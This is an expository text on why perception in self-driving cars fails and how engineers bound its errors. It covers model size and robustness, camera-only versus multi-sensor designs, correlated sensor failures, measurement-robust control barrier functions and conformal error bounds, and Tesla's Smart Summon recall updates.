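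Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change allowed during training. Often, each pixel may change by only a few percent of the brightness range. Suppose fog replaces half the light from dark asphalt, which has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with pale grey at 0.8. The pixel rises to 0.5, which is ten times the change that a 3 percent limit permits. Moving the camera changes the image even more, and a stop sign pictured on a billboard can mislead the controller without any change to the pixels. Adversarial training is therefore worthwhile mainly where someone might attack the system, and only if it covers the kind of attack they would use.

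### Whether larger models are more robust

Large pretrained models usually handle damaged images better than small ones, but they also handle clean images better. Finding out whether size itself makes a model more robust requires comparing models that are equally accurate on clean images.

Dünkel and colleagues used statistics to separate the effect of model size from that of accuracy on clean images in DeiT3, a family of five image classifiers. The larger versions lost less accuracy under snow, fog and changes of style. After the researchers removed the effect of clean-image accuracy, however, size and accuracy on the altered images had a correlation of −0.358, so larger models tended to do slightly worse than smaller ones that were equally accurate on clean images. Five models are too few to establish that size is harmful, but the result doesn't support the idea that size helps by itself.

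In the same study, the training method mattered at least as much. The table shows how much accuracy networks of the same basic design and size lost on altered images, relative to how much AlexNet lost. Self-supervised training uses images without labels.

| Training | Loss relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| Labelled images, older procedure | 0.926 |
| Same, with a larger labelled collection | 0.722 |
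| Self-supervised first, three methods | 0.636 to 0.732 |
| Labelled images, newer procedure (DeiT3) | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. But the newer procedure, using only labelled images, did better than all three self-supervised methods, so results from the older procedure may underestimate how much labelled data helps.

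Larger models don't reliably avoid shortcuts either. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) enlarged ordinary classifiers on several tests where the data change between training and use. This didn't help on two of the tests, and on a third it stopped helping after one increase in size. The paper favors generative classifiers, which model what images with each label look like and pick the label that fits best. Dünkel and colleagues tested one on snow and cartoon images and found it less robust than ordinary classifiers, so the advantage may be limited to certain kinds of change.

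Larger vision-language models are not always more robust. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with size in the Qwen3-VL family, yet on one benchmark every larger model was less robust than the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. In *BRUCE* (2026), a test on scientific images, the two most robust models had 8 billion and 72 billion parameters. *BRUCE* also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on a set of undamaged multiple-choice chemistry questions, and attributes this to their difficulty. But guessing should have produced some correct answers, so a problem with the answer format seems more likely.

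Large models can also look more robust than they are when the test images resemble their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train many current models, contains pictures with the noise, blur and other damage used in ImageNet-C. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures. Accuracy fell sharply and varied widely among the 58 models they tested. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, which older networks could not do. The participants had 2.5 seconds to view each image and 16 categories to choose from, so the result doesn't show that the models would judge the height of a bridge as well as a driver would.

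A model can also become less reliable while its accuracy stays stable. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that damaged images barely changed most models' accuracy on one set of driving questions, but did affect how well their confidence matched their correctness. Accuracy suffered more on another set, which required counting objects and judging directions. Models that can answer many driving questions without an image would likely behave this way.

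A developer may still prefer a large model because it is more accurate on ordinary inputs, provided it runs fast enough. At 65 mph, a car travels 2.9 metres during an extra tenth of a second of computing.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Cost is the simplest argument for using only cameras. Weinberger told IEEE Spectrum that cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so a company can fit them to every car it sells and collect data from all of them. Images also contain information that radar lacks, such as the colour of a traffic light, the text on a sign or a car's brake lights. A second sensor's readings can also conflict with the first's, as Tesla's radar readings did at bridges, and the software then has to select which to use.

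Depth estimates from cameras have also improved. In 2019, Weinberger's group made them much more accurate by converting them into a three-dimensional point cloud like the one a lidar produces, and Karpathy later described a similar technique at Tesla. The estimates can still be ambiguous. Leaf Jiang, whose company sells depth-sensing systems with two widely spaced cameras, gives the example of an adult 50 metres away and a child half as tall 25 metres away, who have the same height in the image. A system that measures distance from the angle between two cameras, or from a laser's travel time, can tell them apart.

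The main argument for adding radar and lidar is that they fail in different conditions than cameras do. Lidar provides its own light, so it works in the dark, and radar penetrates fog that blinds a camera. In the nine reduced-visibility crashes that NHTSA counted, a working radar might have detected the vehicle ahead. Darkness gives cameras less information, but camera-only cars do drive at night. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, therefore overstates the problem when he calls cameras "almost invariably" unable to cope at night in the Austin American-Statesman's *2.6M Tesla vehicles under investigation due to Actually Smart Summon feature* (2025).

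Adding sensors also creates new sources of error. If a camera and a lidar are misaligned by half a degree, they place an object 60 metres away about half a metre apart, and the software may treat it as two objects. If their recordings are 50 milliseconds apart, a car crossing at 30 mph moves 0.7 metres between them.

Crash totals can't show how much of the difference between Waymo's and Tesla's safety records is due to their sensors. Waymo uses lidar and radar, but it also drives in areas it has mapped in detail, has remote staff to help its cars, and does not rely on a person behind the wheel.

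### How often two sensors fail together

Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich told IEEE Spectrum that the chance of three different sensors making the same mistake at once is vanishingly small. That holds only if their failures are unrelated. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one stopped vehicle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vehicle with a probability of

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

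Now suppose that one time in 100,000, a single cause such as packed snow on the front of the car disables both. If c is the probability of this shared cause and q is each sensor's probability of failing for its own reasons, then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q²

If c is 1 in 100,000 and q is 9 in 100,000, each sensor still fails once in 10,000 overall. But both fail together about once in 100,000, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

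| Situation | All sensors fail together |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, independent failures | 1 in 100 million |
| Shared cause once in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Same, with each sensor's own faults ten times rarer | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Same, with a third sensor that the cause also disables | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Shared cause once in a million | about 1 in a million |

When sensors fail together mostly because of a shared cause, improving them or adding more of the same kind hardly helps. Engineers have to make that cause rarer, for instance by heating the sensors and mounting them separately, or add a sensor that it doesn't affect. Software can also be a shared cause. A camera network that learned distances from radar measurements may have learned some of the radar's errors, and faulty fusion software can discard two correct detections.

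The calculation also assumes that the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard. The sensors' false alarm rates then add up, so if each rate is 1 in 10,000, the combined rate is about 2 in 10,000.

Many of the errors in earlier sections would have happened even with extra sensors. The Waymo cars that entered closed lanes and floodwater already had lidar and radar, as did Uber's test car in Tempe. The traffic that hid the police officer from the robotaxi would also have blocked the view of a second camera or a lidar on the same roof.

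### Leaving a margin for perception error

A controller can tolerate perception errors of limited size by acting as if the worst of them were true. As in the fog example, a car at speed v whose brakes take effect after t seconds needs v × t + v² / 14 metres to stop. If the estimated distance is never more than e metres from the truth, the car has to start braking while

estimated distance ≥ v × t + v² / 14 + e

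At 30 metres per second (67 mph) with a half-second delay, the car needs 79 metres to stop. The table shows how the error bound changes the car's behaviour.

| Error bound e | Brakes at an estimated distance of | Stops short of the object by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 79 m | 0 m |
| 5 m | 84 m | 0 to 10 m |
| 20 m | 99 m | 0 to 40 m |

The car needs a larger margin for errors in speed. At 30 metres per second, each metre per second by which it may underestimate its closing speed adds nearly 5 metres to that margin.

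Some perception errors are too large for this approach. Slopes can badly mislead a camera that judges distance only by where an object touches the road. With the earlier half-degree tilt, an object 79 metres away can appear to be 157 metres away, so the car has to brake for anything that appears to be 157 metres away, even though it could be several kilometres away. The simulated aircraft has the same problem. It is safe up to 10 metres from the runway's centreline, so with a position error of up to 4 metres, it has to keep its estimated position within 6 metres of the centreline. An error of 10 metres would leave it no room.

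Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, turn this idea into a general rule. They describe safety with a function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, such as the distance left to the runway's edge. With perfect perception, a simple version of the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

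where k is a positive constant. If k is 0.5 per second, an aircraft 10 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 5 metres per second, but at 1 metre it may approach at only half a metre per second. It therefore never crosses the edge. If the estimated state may be wrong by up to ε, the rule becomes

estimated rate of change of h − ε × (A + B × size of the command) ≥ −k × estimated h

Here A and B depend on how steeply h and the vehicle's response change with the state. The extra term makes the rule stricter as the possible error grows, and it disappears when the error is zero. It also grows with the strength of the command, because uncertainty about the state makes the effect of hard steering or acceleration harder to predict. At each moment, the controller considers the commands that satisfy the rule and picks the one closest to the planner's choice.

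The method kept a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, within its safe states. But if ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the rule. Designers often let such controllers break the rule at a high penalty so that they always produce a command, but the guarantee no longer holds when they break it.

### Why the error bound is hard to justify

The margin is only as good as the number e or ε. In 2019, Dean and colleagues combined their bound on the error near training data with a controller designed to stay close to that data. Let R be the largest perception error at the training states, S, as before, the most the error can grow per metre from them, and n the distance the vehicle would stray even with perfect perception. If each metre of perception error moves the vehicle by at most K metres, then

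error ≤ R + S × distance

distance ≤ n + K × error

Substituting the second line into the first gives

error ≤ (R + S × n) / (1 − S × K)

as long as S × K is less than 1 and the vehicle stays within the radius where S applies. (The published formula omits the S before n, apparently by mistake.) With R at 0.1 metres, S at 0.2 and n at 0.5 metres, the error stays below 0.33 metres if K is 2, and below 1 metre if K is 4. If K is 5, there is no bound at all, because each error can carry the vehicle far enough to cause another just as large.

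The test used images from a simulated car's dashboard camera and a simple model of the car's motion around a fixed loop. Controllers designed with this condition stayed near the training data, while standard ones drifted away from it until perception failed. However, a controller that responds less to perception errors also reacts more slowly and follows a changing route less closely.

A low average error can't replace such a bound. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) constructs a system whose perception is accurate everywhere in a well-tested region except around one point. The error there makes the system unstable but would hardly affect the average. Sampling can easily miss such a point, and the largest error in a sample is usually smaller than the largest possible error.

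A statistical bound is less strict, since it only has to hold for a chosen share of images. Engineers might use conformal calibration to find an error size that 99.9 percent of images stay below. At ten images a second, the error would still exceed the bound once every 100 seconds on average. A single bound for all conditions is also larger than necessary in some of them, because perception errors depend on where the vehicle is. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that a robot's camera is much less accurate near the edge of its view, and calculates separate bounds for different situations. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly varies the bound with the state of the system.

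Using the bound can also invalidate it, because the controller becomes more cautious. It brakes earlier and takes different paths, so its camera records different images from those used to compute the bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem by changing the controller in small steps and limiting how much the error can grow at each step. The method deals with errors in a learned model of how the vehicle moves, so it would need to be adapted for cameras.

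None of these methods bounds the error on inputs unlike the calibration data. A network whose errors were measured on 10,000 foggy images could make larger ones in its first dust storm. Some errors also can't be measured as distances. A car may measure the distance to a billboard accurately and still stop for a stop sign pictured on it.

### Repairing Smart Summon with software updates

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move their car across a parking lot with a phone app, is an example of how a company repairs perception in cars it has already sold. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into an estimated 2,585,000 vehicles on 6 January 2025, after reports that cars had hit posts and parked vehicles they failed to detect. It knew of 16 incidents then, including some with an earlier version of the feature.

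When the agency closed the case on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes (NHTSA, 2026), and no injuries. Most of the increase came from Tesla's own records. The cars typically hit parking gates, neighbouring vehicles or short bollards early in a session, when the user's app did not show the full surroundings. In two crashes, snow covered the front cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. The app showed the obstructed view, but the users did not stop the car.

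Tesla released six updates in 2025. The table combines the closing document with a list of the changes in NHTSA's public file.

| Released to existing cars | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January (two updates) | Turn off one blockage detector indoors, in tunnels and near closed garage doors | Rely on other checks that work better there |
| 20 and 30 January | Apply stricter visibility checks to the front cameras | Miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation |
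| 6 February | Install a new network that maps which space around the car is occupied | Reconstruct obstacles more accurately, especially moving gates |
| 11 September | Use gate detections from a separate object-detection network | Respond better to gates |

The closing document dates the last update to 20 November, which the list gives as the date it reached newly built cars.

The two January updates that turned off a detector probably dealt with false alarms. A dark tunnel or a blank garage door can look much like a covered lens, so a rule strict enough to catch snow may also stop a car in a garage. Tesla therefore used different checks in different places. The second detection network adds some redundancy, but it uses the same cameras, so snow on the lens can disable both networks.

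NHTSA closed the investigation because incidents were rare and minor, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. The agency said incidents occurred in "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions. With 159 incidents in at least two million sessions, the reported rate is below 1 in 12,000, although owners may not report every minor incident. NHTSA does not compare incident rates before and after the updates, so we can't tell from its decision how much they helped.

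These failures were tolerable at low speed while Tesla worked on them. Full Self-Driving also depends on cameras that snow, fog or glare can obscure, but it operates at highway speeds.
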